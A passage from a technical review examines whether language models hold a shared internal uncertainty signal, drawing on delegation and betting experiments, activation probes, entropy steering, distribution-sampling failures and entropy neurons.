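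Models also change answers simply because the prompt is different. Ackerman measured this with a neutral version of the game, telling models that their earlier response had been lost. Each model's score was the increase in its rate of changed answers from the neutral version to the game, divided by the largest possible increase. A model that changed 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game would score $(50-20)/(100-20)$, or about 0.38.

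Many models scored above zero, but some could have done so by guessing, picking implausible options or answering more randomly. In the interim report, four models were checked. When they switched answers, they chose their second-favourite baseline answer 44% to 73% of the time, against 33% for a random pick among the other three options, so it is unlikely that they were picking implausible ones. More random answering was harder to rule out, because entropy rose in Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the full study, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both question sets.

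The models that did well in this game were often not the ones that did well at delegating, so Ackerman treats the two as separate skills. Models were also more likely to change their answer when baseline entropy was high. Ackerman contrasts this with what people would presumably do, but the instruction may simply lower the favourite answer's logit by a modest amount, which would change the choice only where that answer's lead was small. The game is therefore better evidence that models can anticipate an answer than that they can assess their confidence in it.

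### When actions contradict confidence

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski et al., 2025) tested seven models for the same link between confidence and action in three other settings. In the first, models estimated the probabilities of 366 future events. In a separate prompt, they saw market odds and had $100 to bet. To choose the side its own estimate favours, a model only has to compare that estimate with the market's, and nearly all the models could do this for a coin toss. On real events, no model chose that side more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their estimates more than half the time.

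When the researchers changed the rule for how much to risk, the models mostly stayed on the same side, with a correlation of around 0.9. Something stable was therefore guiding the bets, but it wasn't the probability the models had given earlier. The betting prompt told models to form a new estimate with the market price in view, so their estimates may have changed.

The other two settings gave milder results. In one, models could call a reliable search tool if they were unsure of a trivia answer, and in the other they had to respond to a user who said their answer was wrong. Pal and colleagues sorted the questions into ten groups by the model's confidence and checked whether it kept its own answer more often as confidence rose. A score of 1 means this rate never fell from one group to the next. When users challenged the answer, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B ranged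 from −0.89 on SimpleQA to 0.99 on school maths problems, with only the questions changed.

We can't compare these scores with Ackerman's correlations. If a model kept its answer 50% of the time in the least confident group, and that rate rose by one point per group to 59% in the most confident, it would score a perfect 1 even though confidence barely affected its decisions.

It also matters which measure of confidence researchers use. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, agreement among repeated samples matched behaviour best on average (0.61), followed by the probability of "true" when they asked the model whether its answer was true (0.47), and then stated confidence (0.36). They didn't use every measure in every setting, so the ranking is rough. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability on the same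 items, although on easier benchmarks neither was consistently better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that which of the two looks better can depend on how researchers set up the comparison. An action that contradicts stated confidence may therefore still agree with answer probability. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that each of these two measures independently predicts abstention.

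Pal and colleagues doubt that models have a fixed internal confidence, and one of their smaller results supports this. Asking open models to add a confidence rating to their first answer raised the sampling-based consistency score for user challenges by 0.19. If an internal signal governed behaviour regardless of the prompt, this request shouldn't raise the score, although the written rating could also have influenced the next reply as text.

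A statement of confidence or doubt in a model's reasoning can have a large effect on whether it delegates. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) let reasoning models work through a question, then inserted one sentence just before the end of the reasoning, either "I feel confident in my answer" or its negation. The model could continue reasoning before it answered or delegated by calling a tool. Across nine open-weight models and two question sets, models delegated more often after the sentence of doubt than after the sentence of confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. In two larger models, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

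If the models had weighed the sentence against a good sense of their own ability, doubt should mainly have changed their decisions on questions they couldn't answer. Only 42% of the changes were in the right direction, a median of 2 points better than if the same number of changes had been spread over the questions at random. This is the best behavioural evidence for the surface-feature account, at least for the version in which models respond to an unsure tone. The models may still have a signal of their own, because an explicit sentence placed right before the decision could have overridden it.

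### Statistical decision confidence

Difficulty is much easier to control in a simple visual task, where the experimenter sets it. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, used such tasks to ask what the gap between two answer logits represents. Their benchmark is statistical decision confidence, a theory from neuroscience that closely resembles Fleming and Daw's first-order model. The answer again depends on the sign of a noisy internal sample,

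$$d = \Delta + \epsilon$$

where the evidence $\Delta$ is positive if answer A is right and negative if B is. Confidence, the probability of being correct, rises with the distance of $d$ from zero. The researchers tested whether the logit difference, $\mathrm{LD} = \ell_A - \ell_B$, behaves like $d$.

The theory predicts that as the evidence for A grows, the model will choose A more often and the logit difference (LD) will rise steadily. These are weak tests, since many crude scores would pass them. The theory also predicts that among trials of equal difficulty, the model will be correct more often when the gap between the logits is larger.

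The fourth signature is less intuitive. As the evidence gets stronger, the gap should grow on correct trials but *shrink* on errors, which gives a plot known as the folded X. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, the numbers are:

| Strength of evidence | Error rate | Average distance of $d$ from zero when right | Average distance when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
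| 2 | 2% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

When the evidence is strong, only unusually large noise can cause an error, and it will rarely push $d$ far past zero. A score that only reflected how easy the picture looked would rise with stronger evidence on errors as well as on correct answers.

A model without sampling gives identical logits for identical inputs, so it has no noise of this kind. Kumaran and colleagues created a substitute by varying irrelevant details, such as the exact noise pattern or the position of a shape, while keeping the evidence constant. Qwen2.5-VL 7B judged which of two patches had higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was round or angular. It showed all four signatures in every task. In the contrast task, the logit gap rose with the strength of the evidence on correct trials (slope +8.08) and fell on errors (slope −1.11). Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Gemini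 3 Flash gave similar results on the tasks the researchers analysed, except that Gemma 3's error slope for contrast was flat.

The pattern also appeared in a memory task in which Qwen chose the more populous of two cities. Qwen was right only 62% of the time, and the actual population ratio predicted its choices poorly. But as the ratio rose, the gap between the logits still grew on correct trials and shrank on errors. Among pairs with similar ratios, Qwen was more likely to be right when the gap was larger. Presumably the model's recall of the two cities varied a good deal from pair to pair, and the logits reflected that.

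The results were less clear for questions about blurred scenes of several objects. The logit gap still predicted correctness after accounting for the amount of blur, but on errors it stayed flat or rose as the picture got sharper. Kumaran and colleagues call this unresolved rather than a failure, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the theory makes no definite prediction about the folded X. That is reasonable, but it limits the strictest test to tasks simple enough to have a known evidence scale.

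Even where all four signatures hold, the model may not be computing a probability of being correct, because any quantity that rises with $d$ would produce the same patterns. These experiments did not vary the reliability of the evidence independently of its strength, which would be necessary to distinguish such a probability from raw evidence.

LD is also limited as a candidate for a shared signal because it is tied to two particular answers and has a sign. A model that abstains when it is unsure must respond to the size of the gap, whichever answer leads. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by showing Qwen its earlier contrast judgement and asking it to submit the answer or abstain. The logit gap predicted abstention better than the physical contrast did (0.840 against 0.796, where 0.5 is chance), and it still predicted abstention among trials of similar contrast. The answers Qwen submitted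 were 99.95% correct, compared with 92.2% overall.

Kumaran and colleagues overstate the quality of the policy when they call it near-optimal. The prompt told Qwen to abstain if it thought its answer had less than a 60% chance of being correct. Qwen abstained on 88% of trials, and its answers on those trials were correct 91% of the time. Its decisions agreed with a simple threshold on the logit gap in 92% of trials, but two unrelated rules that each abstained this often would agree in 78%. Like the models in the penalty test, Qwen was far better at ranking its answers than at setting a cut-off.

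### One signal, or several that rise and fall together

The ranking results suggest that some usable signal probably exists, since delegation and abstention track how settled an answer is even after controlling for visible difficulty. Poor cut-offs and misleading cues can explain why the same models often act against their confidence. But these experiments cannot establish how many signals there are. Suppose delegation depends on one internal quantity and stated confidence on another, and the two quantities are related only because each correlates at 0.8 with the difficulty of the question. They would still correlate with each other at 0.64, much as two noisy readings of a single signal might.

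Behavioural experiments also can't show that a signal is independent of the prompt. Ackerman measured entropy in the baseline test and delegation in the game. On questions the models chose to answer in the game, nearly 30% of their answers differed from their baseline answers, so their uncertainty when they decided may have differed from their uncertainty at baseline. Checking whether the same internal quantity forms under both prompts requires looking at the activations.

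## Reading uncertainty from activations: one signal or several?

To train a probe for uncertainty, researchers run a model on hundreds or thousands of questions and save the activation $h$ at one layer and token position for each. They label each question by whether the model answered it correctly. Logistic regression then finds the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that make the following formula fit the labels best:

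$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The vector $w$ is the probe's direction. Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the sensitivity measure described earlier, where a score of 0.5 is chance.

The labels record whether each answer is correct, not how uncertain the model was, so the probe can learn anything that correlates with correctness. Suppose a model gets the capitals of European countries right but those of African countries wrong. A probe trained on questions about capitals could do well by detecting which continent the question is about. Held-out questions from the same dataset wouldn't reveal this, because they cover the same continents. The probe therefore needs to be tested on other datasets, such as arithmetic questions, where detecting the continent wouldn't help but a direction for the model's general uncertainty should still work.

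### A different direction for each dataset

*Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (Cohen, Fahn and de Melo) ran this test on 16 datasets covering trivia, common sense, school science, maths problems and programming. The researchers trained a probe for every dataset at every layer of nine models, using activations from before the model answered. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer's accuracy at predicting correctness ranged from 58% to 76% across datasets. Picking the best of 32 layers slightly inflates these accuracies. Also, 50% is the right baseline only when right and wrong answers are equally common.

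Most probes fell close to chance on other datasets, and most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity near zero. The main exceptions were between similar datasets. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on any of three sets of maths word problems worked on the other two, and probes transferred to some extent among the factual datasets. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models have several distinct kinds of uncertainty.

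As with steering vectors, low cosine similarity between two probes is weak evidence that they read separate signals. Suppose each probe's direction is the sum of a shared component of length 1 and a component of length 3 that reflects quirks of its own dataset. If the two dataset components are orthogonal to each other and to the shared one, the probes' cosine similarity is $1/(1+9) = 0.1$. Transfer results are more direct evidence, but they depend on the offset $b$ as well as the direction. Suppose a geography probe scores right answers at 1 and wrong ones at −1, with a cut-off of 0. If arithmetic questions raise every score by 3, right answers score 4 and wrong ones score 2, so the probe classifies them all as right. Accuracy on an even mix falls to 50%, but AUROC is still 1 because every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

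Probes worked best between halfway and three quarters of the way through the layers. Model size made little difference, with the 1-billion-parameter Llama only about one percentage point behind the 3- and 8-billion versions at its best layer. Cohen and colleagues also report that instruction tuning improved the probes, moved the best layer earlier and helped directions transfer between datasets, and that training a model with a special "I don't know" token brought similar gains. But accuracy did not improve consistently. If we average the best-layer accuracies over the 16 datasets, instruction tuning raised them from 69% to 73% in Llama-3.1-8B but left them at 72% in Qwen3-14B, and the "I don't know" training lowered them from 69% to 67% in Mistral. The better transfer is more relevant here, since it would mean that a shared signal partly comes from post-training.

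### How much carries over

Braun and colleagues avoid the cut-off problem by reporting AUROC. They fitted probes on 256 responses from one of four benchmarks (exam questions, olympiad maths, graduate-level questions and trivia) and tested them on the other three. The probes used the activation at the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The table compares logistic regression with a plain difference of means, which researchers also use to compute steering vectors.

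| Model | Logistic regression, same benchmark | Logistic regression, new benchmarks | Difference of means, same benchmark | Difference of means, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Magistral 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Probes fitted with logistic regression lost 13 to 16 points when tested on new benchmarks, while difference-of-means probes lost only 1 to 4. I therefore think the fitting method explains a good part of why there seem to be several signals. With 256 examples and thousands of dimensions, logistic regression can separate right from wrong answers using many small quirks of the dataset, whereas averaging mostly keeps the large, consistent differences. In Gemma 4, a logistic probe fitted on the graduate-level questions scored 0.84 on olympiad maths but 0.49 on trivia. A difference-of-means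 probe fitted on the same questions scored 0.85 on the maths and 0.72 on the trivia.

The signal that transfers between benchmarks may not be uncertainty. Wrong answers came after longer reasoning, and length alone had an average AUROC of 0.69. When Braun and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, the difference-of-means direction still scored 0.62 to 0.67 on new benchmarks. The average entropy of the model's output scored about the same (0.63 to 0.69) without a probe. The direction could therefore reflect the output distribution or difficulty.

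Correctness labels also make the test harder than it should be. Suppose a model has a single uncertainty signal that predicts errors well on trivia but poorly on common misconceptions, where the model is confidently wrong. Probes trained to predict correctness on the two datasets would differ even though the signal was the same. Consistent with this, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that for long answers, linear probes could still do well when trained on each dataset separately, but the relationship between activations and correctness seemed to change between datasets. How well the probes transferred also depended heavily on how the researchers scored correctness. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found that probes on raw activations did well on the dataset they were trained on, while more structured features transferred better to new ones.

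*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) separates uncertainty from incorrectness directly, using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. In two models, some features tracked only uncertainty, some only incorrectness and some both, and the two pure kinds had opposite functional roles. In Llama, mixed features selected on one set of exam questions also transferred well to science questions and reading comprehension. A probe that predicts errors may therefore rely on a signal that only partly reflects how unsure the model is.

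The prompt can also affect how well a probe transfers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) studied probes that separate true statements from false ones. One probe trained on arithmetic transferred only weakly to factual statements when the prompt contained no instruction, but its AUROC reached 0.96 when the prompt told the model to assess truth. The study tested truth rather than uncertainty, but it calls for caution in claiming that an uncertainty signal is independent of the prompt, because an instruction may align directions that would otherwise differ.

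### The same probe in other languages

Translation changes almost all the words of a question while keeping its meaning. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a correctness probe on French questions and applied it unchanged to five other languages. The probe applied one linear direction to a learned weighted average of the activations at all layers. These are its AUROC scores in Qwen3 8B, at the last token of the answer, on open-ended questions (MKQA) and questions adapted from multiple-choice exams (Global-MMLU). The scores in brackets come from probes trained on the target language.

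| Language | MKQA | Global-MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Spanish | 0.82 (0.83) | 0.74 (0.77) |
| Russian | 0.80 (0.79) | 0.72 (0.80) |
| Polish | 0.73 (0.82) | 0.75 (0.79) |
| English | 0.70 (0.78) | 0.72 (0.76) |
| Japanese | 0.64 (0.87) | 0.72 (0.79) |

Transfer was generally weaker to more distant languages but stayed above chance even in Japanese. The middle layers mattered most, since removing them from the average made the probe perform worse. Removing later layers sometimes helped, perhaps because those layers hold information specific to French. A probe with equal weights on all layers did about as well and showed the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't depend on the learned weights.

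The ranking of answers carried over better than the probabilities did. On the Russian exam questions, the average gap between the probe's predicted probability and the actual accuracy was 42 percentage points, compared with 16 in French. Kyriakou and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to differences in how often the model is right in each language, which the offset $b$ can't account for in advance.

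This is good evidence against correctness probes depending only on particular words, since a French cue word would be no help in Russian. It does little to separate uncertainty from difficulty, because both datasets ask the same questions in every language, and a question about an obscure singer is hard in all of them. On MKQA, the probability the model gave to its own answer, adjusted for length, did about as well as the probe in Spanish and Russian and much better in Japanese (0.81 against 0.64), so the probe missed some of the information in the output distribution.

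### Four kinds of uncertainty

Braun and colleagues started from published lists of words that express doubt or certainty, rather than training on correctness. They sorted the words into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness (missing information), conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For example, "unclear" went under ambiguity and "contradictory" under conflicting evidence.

The researchers next found a direction at a middle layer for each word. Let $\bar J$ be the activation-to-logit matrix $J$ from earlier, averaged over generic text. The direction that raises the logit of word $a$ fastest is $g_a = \bar J^\top e_a$, where $e_a$ is a vector with a 1 for that word and 0 for all others. For each category, the researchers averaged the directions of the doubt words, subtracted the average for the certainty words, and adjusted the four resulting directions to be at right angles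 to each other.

To read a token, they project its activation onto the four directions and rescale the four numbers to a combined length of 1. Each rescaled number $\hat\alpha_c$ then becomes a positive score:

$$s_c = \log\left(1+e^{2\hat\alpha_c}\right)$$

Dividing the four scores by their sum gives the mix of categories at that token. A token that projects only onto ambiguity has scores of 2.13, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.69, so its mix is 51% ambiguity. Because of this rescaling, every token gets a mix, however little uncertainty there is.

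For example, the researchers asked Qwen3.5 whether Hamlet was left-handed and whether he loved Ophelia. The part of its answer saying that Shakespeare never specifies Hamlet's handedness read as incompleteness, and a later part contrasting Hamlet's love with his cruelty read as conflicting evidence. These labels describe the text sensibly, but the example doesn't show that the model doubted its own answer, because a model can be quite certain that Shakespeare never specified something.

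The better evidence for that comes from predicting errors. The researchers combined the four scores at the end of the reasoning into one number. Among responses of similar length, this number predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.68 in the three models, compared with only 0.52 to 0.59 for a count of the doubt words in the reasoning. In Gemma 4, the full method, which multiplies the combined score by average output entropy, did just as well on the 77% of responses whose reasoning contained none of the doubt words. So the readout isn't merely detecting hedges that the model has already written.

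The researchers forced the four directions to be at right angles, so the angles are not evidence of four separate signals. In a more informative experiment, they wrote twelve pairs of prompts per category. The prompts in each pair were identical except that one had the problem and the other resolved it, and the average difference in activations gave a direction for each category. The directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence had cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.65 with one another. If three directions all have a similarity of 0.6, each has a similarity of about 0.86 to their average, so most of what these directions capture is shared. But the shared part may be something like "this question has a flaw", which a model must notice to understand the question.

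Multiplying the combined score by output entropy improved error prediction by 0.7 to 2.1 points over the better of the two alone. Braun and colleagues treat this as evidence that the score and entropy are complementary signals. They may be, but combining two noisy measurements of the same signal would also improve prediction.

Their steering test is weak evidence. They added each direction in Qwen3.5 while it read simple questions, and the model hesitated or expressed less confidence in its answers. They give only examples from this one model, without a success rate or a comparison with random vectors. The vectors were also large. They were added at 23 successive layers, so a strength of 8% per layer would add up to more than the activation's original length if later layers did nothing to counteract them. The surface-feature account also predicts the same result, since directions derived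 from words such as "unclear" and "contradictory" should make a model write doubtful text whether or not it has a signal of its own uncertainty.

### Do answers and confidence use the same components?

The same parts of a model can produce different directions. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the parts rather than the directions. They sampled 32 answers to each question from eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, and trained a probe on the last layer to predict the share that were correct. They then damaged the models in various ways and checked whether the answers and the probe's predictions got worse together.

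In the most precise version, they blanked out the subject of a question, such as a person's name, and then restored the original activations at one layer and token position at a time. For each position $\ell$, they recorded the probability $m$ of the correct answer and the probe's output $p$. If the two depend on the same parts, a restoration should recover both to the same degree:

$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}}(\ell)-m_{\text{blanked}}}{m_{\text{original}}-m_{\text{blanked}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}}(\ell)-p_{\text{blanked}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{blanked}}}$$

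If blanking lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.1, a restoration that raises it to 0.45 recovers half the loss, and the probe should recover half of its loss too. This prediction usually explained over 60% of the variation in $m$. It explained less, a median of 33%, when whole attention or feed-forward layers were switched off one at a time, but it still beat a random reshuffling of the layers in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

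In one of the exceptions, the researchers restored the word "Google" in a question about who owns Google Street View. Gemma 2 became less likely to answer "Google", but the probe's confidence score rose.

Teplica and colleagues conclude that confidence comes mainly from the question-answering process rather than from a separate calculation. I think this is right for their probe, but their experimental design made this result likely. The probe reads the same last-layer activation that the model turns into an answer, so damage that changes the answer will tend to change the probe's output too. The researchers also added the probe themselves, and the model may never compute anything like it. The result fits first-order confidence, in Fleming and Daw's sense, but it is weak evidence about whether stated confidence or abstention draws on the same information.

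### An entropy code that barely affects the output

The output probabilities are a fixed function of the last layer's activation, so their entropy, which is one measure of uncertainty, can always be recovered from it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested whether a readable code for entropy also has a causal effect. They used entropy as the label, which avoids the problem with labeling by correctness.

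They started from the observation that chat models are far more certain when continuing their own text. They measured uncertainty as entropy in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats). For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web text. Part of that gap comes from the kind of text, but the model also had lower entropy on its own replies than on other chat models' replies to the same questions. The same was true of the four other models they compared. The base model, before chat training, showed no such difference.

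To look for an internal code, the researchers sorted activations at layer 21 of 80 by the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, divided them into bins, and averaged each bin. The averages formed an orderly curve from low to high entropy. They did the same for several related quantities, including the surprise of the token the model had just read. If the model gave that token probability $P$, the token's surprise is $S = -\ln P$. A probability of 0.5 gives a surprise of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6 nats.

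The codes for the model's own text and for other text pointed in very different directions. Asvin G. and Lindsey first compared the chat model on its own replies with the base model on web text. At matching values of entropy or surprise, the average cosine similarity between the codes stayed near zero across all 80 layers. At layer 21 it ranged from −0.06 to −0.38, although the curves for six of the eight quantities had much the same shape in both cases.

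Part of this could come from the method, which measures each bin relative to an average. If each set of text has its own average, an entropy of 0.5 nats is unusually high for the model's own replies but unusually low for web text, so the two bins would point in opposite directions even along a single shared line. The comparison also changes the model and the format. A control experiment is more convincing because the researchers kept both fixed, using the chat model and the conversation format, and only swapped in replies written by a small Qwen model. The codes remained nearly as orthogonal, though the Qwen replies presumably still differed somewhat in average entropy.

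So an entropy probe trained on a model's own writing may fail on text that someone else wrote, even when the model and format are the same. This is a problem for the claim that the signal is independent of the prompt, at least for entropy at this point in the network.

The steering results are the most important part. To steer towards bin $k$, the researchers added a multiple of the difference between that bin's average $c_k$ and the overall average $\bar c$:

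$$h' = h + f\,(c_k - \bar c)$$

The steering test for the own-text entropy code used $f = 1.5$ at layers 4 to 20. The bins covered 0 to 0.93 nats, so if the code determined the output's entropy, steering from the lowest bin to the highest should have raised that entropy by about 0.9 nats. The entropy changed by 0.04 nats in eight chat contexts and 0.06 nats in eight passages of web text.

Steering along the surprise code with $f = 0.5$ at layers 0 to 39 did change the entropy of the output. Steering toward high-surprise bins raised it and steering toward low-surprise bins lowered it, by roughly as much as the bins differed. An effect in both directions is hard to explain as general disruption.

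An experiment without steering supports this. The researchers fixed a context, added one next token, and measured how the entropy changed from $H$ to $H'$ depending on how likely that token had been. The results roughly followed a straight line:

$$\frac{H'-H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

The average surprise of a token sampled from the model's own distribution equals the entropy $H$, so $S - H$ measures how much more surprising the token was than expected. More surprising tokens led to higher entropy afterwards, and the sensitivity $a$ was similar in chat and web text. In the chat format, $\beta$ was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

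Someone with only the probing results would have picked the wrong code for controlling entropy. The entropy code was orderly and easy to read, but the code that changed entropy represented the *previous* token. A model's uncertainty can be read from many activations, but most of these signals may be by-products, in which case changing them would not change the uncertainty.

A related experiment suggests that reports and output entropy can depend on different information. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama whether somebody else had written the start of its reply. They could flip the verdict by replacing the information the model had stored about the user's question. When they kept only the part of this change within the entropy and surprise codes, the verdict didn't change, while the rest had the full effect. A verdict about authorship is not a confidence rating, but the shared-signal account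 requires reports and choices to draw on a common source, which they didn't do in this experiment.

Failing to change a behaviour by steering along a direction doesn't prove that the model doesn't use that direction, though. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examines a direction linked to one kind of failure on medical questions. Steering did not correct the failures, but *erasing* the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points over 1,273 questions. On a subset of 300, erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while the largest drop from erasing any of ten random directions was 2.0. The model may need that direction, or the direction may overlap with something else the model needs. Asvin G. and Lindsey's steering test can't show which of these, if either, is true of their entropy code.

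Their null result also covers only the first quarter of the network. Cohen and colleagues' probes worked best between halfway and three quarters of the way through, so an entropy code at those depths might have more effect. Steering with the surprise code had the advantage of covering twice as many layers and reaching the middle of the network.

The result is even less conclusive for short decisions, such as choosing "lamp" or "river". In ordinary prose, much of the entropy comes from wording. A model may give "The" and "A" similar probabilities as the start of a sentence even when the content of the sentence is settled, whereas in a forced choice the next token is the decision. It is also unclear which code would apply, because the model has only read someone else's prompt and hasn't written anything yet.

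Asvin G. and Lindsey tested whether the entropy code changes output entropy, but a shared signal wouldn't have to do that. The model could first make its choice, then use a readout of how settled that choice is to decide whether to abstain or what confidence to state. Editing the readout would change those behaviours without changing the split between "lamp" and "river". Testing this would require steering the code in a model that has the option to abstain, which nobody did here.

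## Telling a model to be more or less certain when no answer is right

*Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tested whether models can change their own entropy on request. The researchers gave a range of open-source models forced choices like "lamp" or "river" and told them to make their output as certain or as uncertain as possible. Several models shifted their entropy in the requested direction, and more explicit prompts improved the results.

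The researchers then compared the models' activations and found a linear direction that the models use when following these instructions. Steering along it changed entropy even when the prompt didn't include such an instruction. They take this as a sign that deliberate control of entropy has an identifiable internal representation.

The paper's abstract doesn't name the models or give effect sizes, so it supports the claim that the effect exists but doesn't show how large it is. It also doesn't mention whether steering raised entropy regardless of which word was more likely. That check is needed to distinguish a change in certainty from a push towards one word.

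The instruction to be more certain is probably easier to follow, because instruction-tuned models often put nearly all their probability on one option already. Success at raising entropy would be more informative, and other experiments suggest that models have difficulty doing this.

### Changing the spread without hitting a target

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, with 100 separate calls for each probability. In every model, the share of "1" answers was close to a step function of the requested probability. When the prompt asked for "1" 49% of the time, the models answered "0" almost every time. Raising the sampling temperature of Gemini 2.5 Pro to its maximum made essentially no difference.

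When asked to choose evenly between two words, Gemini still favored one of them. Across eleven word pairs, it chose the favored word 75.5% of the time when the prompt listed that word first and 62.6% when it came second. When the prompt asked for the favored word 49% of the time instead of 50%, Gemini never chose it, even when it was listed first. The models seem to have used the percentages to decide which word to give rather than how often to give it.

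In one problem about assigning a DNA read to one of two genes, five models correctly worked out that they should choose gene A 40% of the time and then almost never chose it, so they had not simply misunderstood the request. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* measured this gap using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. A model that always answers A when the target is 70% A and 30% B has a distance of 0.3. Over five targets, GPT-4o's answers had an average distance of 0.52. Six changes to the prompt and a step-by-step sampling procedure brought this no lower than 0.43. When GPT-4o described the distribution instead, the distance was 0.03.

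A model can fail in these ways and still have coarse control of its entropy, because changing the spread is much easier than matching a target. Suppose a model favours "lamp" by 2 logits, and the gap shrinks to 1 when it is told to be as uncertain as possible. Its entropy rises, as requested, but it still chooses "lamp" 73% of the time, a distance of 0.23 from an even split.

How much an instruction changes the entropy also depends on the starting gap between the top two logits. In GPT-4o, this gap ranged from 3.75 to over 16, depending on the target. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would take a sampling temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting is 2. If an instruction halved that gap to 7, the entropy would still be only about 0.01 bits. So a model may appear unable to follow the instruction even though its logits have moved a long way. This could be one reason only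 some models succeeded in the forced-choice experiment, and it is also a reason to report changes in both the logit gap and the entropy.

Post-training seems to cause much of the collapse. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance from the target was 0.20 for the base model, 0.54 for the instruction-tuned model, and 0.17 for a version with extra training on code. In OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage, the distance grew from 0.24 to 0.32, 0.41 and then 0.44 over the course of post-training. Asvin G. and Lindsey found a related effect on whole topics when they gave Llama-3.1-70B prompts such as "Think of a food" fifty times each. The instruction-tuned version gave the same topic much more often than the base version did. They also found that post-trained models have especially low entropy when writing as the assistant, as they do when answering a forced choice in chat format.

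Models probably struggle to match a requested distribution because developers don't reward them for it, not because they can't learn to. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out that current training gives models no incentive to do this, and compares two ways of fine-tuning them for it. One trains the model on the correct probability of every possible answer, and the other trains it on many answers drawn from the target distribution. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes earlier work in which both kinds of fine-tuning improved sampling, even on families of distributions absent from the training data.

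### How entropy can change while the preferred word stays the same

To follow the instruction, a model has to shrink or widen the gap between two logits without necessarily changing which is larger. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes one mechanism that can do this. A neuron here is a single unit in a feed-forward layer, and it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. For some neurons in the last layer, the vectors they add are unusually long but have almost no direct effect on the logits. Earlier researchers had called these entropy neurons because activating them changed the entropy of the output.

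In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. About a dozen directions in that 768-dimensional space contribute almost nothing to any logit, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions. They still affect the output because of layer normalisation, a step that divides the vector by the standard deviation of its entries just before the unembedding. If we ignore centring and learned constants, adding a vector $n$ that lies in these directions and at right angles to the activation $x$ changes every logit by the same factor:

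$$z_i' = z_i\,\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert n\rVert^2}}$$

If $n$ is $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as $x$, all the logits halve, which raises entropy without changing which word is ahead.

To test this explanation, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once letting the normalisation scale adjust and once holding it fixed. Fixing the scale removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The researchers found entropy neurons in five model families, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by over 3% but changed prediction loss by only 0.1%. In versions of the model without layer normalisation, the same ablation left the loss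 almost unchanged.

GPT-2 Small uses these neurons without any instruction. When a passage repeats, the model becomes very confident about the next token. Stolfo and colleagues kept one entropy neuron from rising above its average activation on the first reading during the repeat, and entropy fell by up to 70%. The neuron had been lowering the model's confidence, which increases the loss slightly when the prediction is right and reduces it a lot when the model is confidently wrong. Its activity depended partly on the attention heads that detect repetition. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons regulate copying from the context.

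It isn't known whether models use entropy neurons to follow an instruction to be uncertain. One reason to doubt that these neurons would be enough on their own is that they rescale the logits of the whole vocabulary. Suppose "lamp" has a logit of 0, "river" −2 and each of 50,000 other tokens −15. The other tokens together have about 1% of the probability. If all the logits are halved, the other tokens have about 95%, and the model will usually answer with neither word. Real logits vary more than this, but shrinking them a lot would still tend to break the format of the answer.

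Researchers can check for this by reporting how much probability stays on the two options. If entropy between the options rises a lot while they keep nearly all the probability, something must be narrowing the gap between them specifically, probably in earlier layers. Entropy calculated only over the two options would not show whether they had kept that probability.

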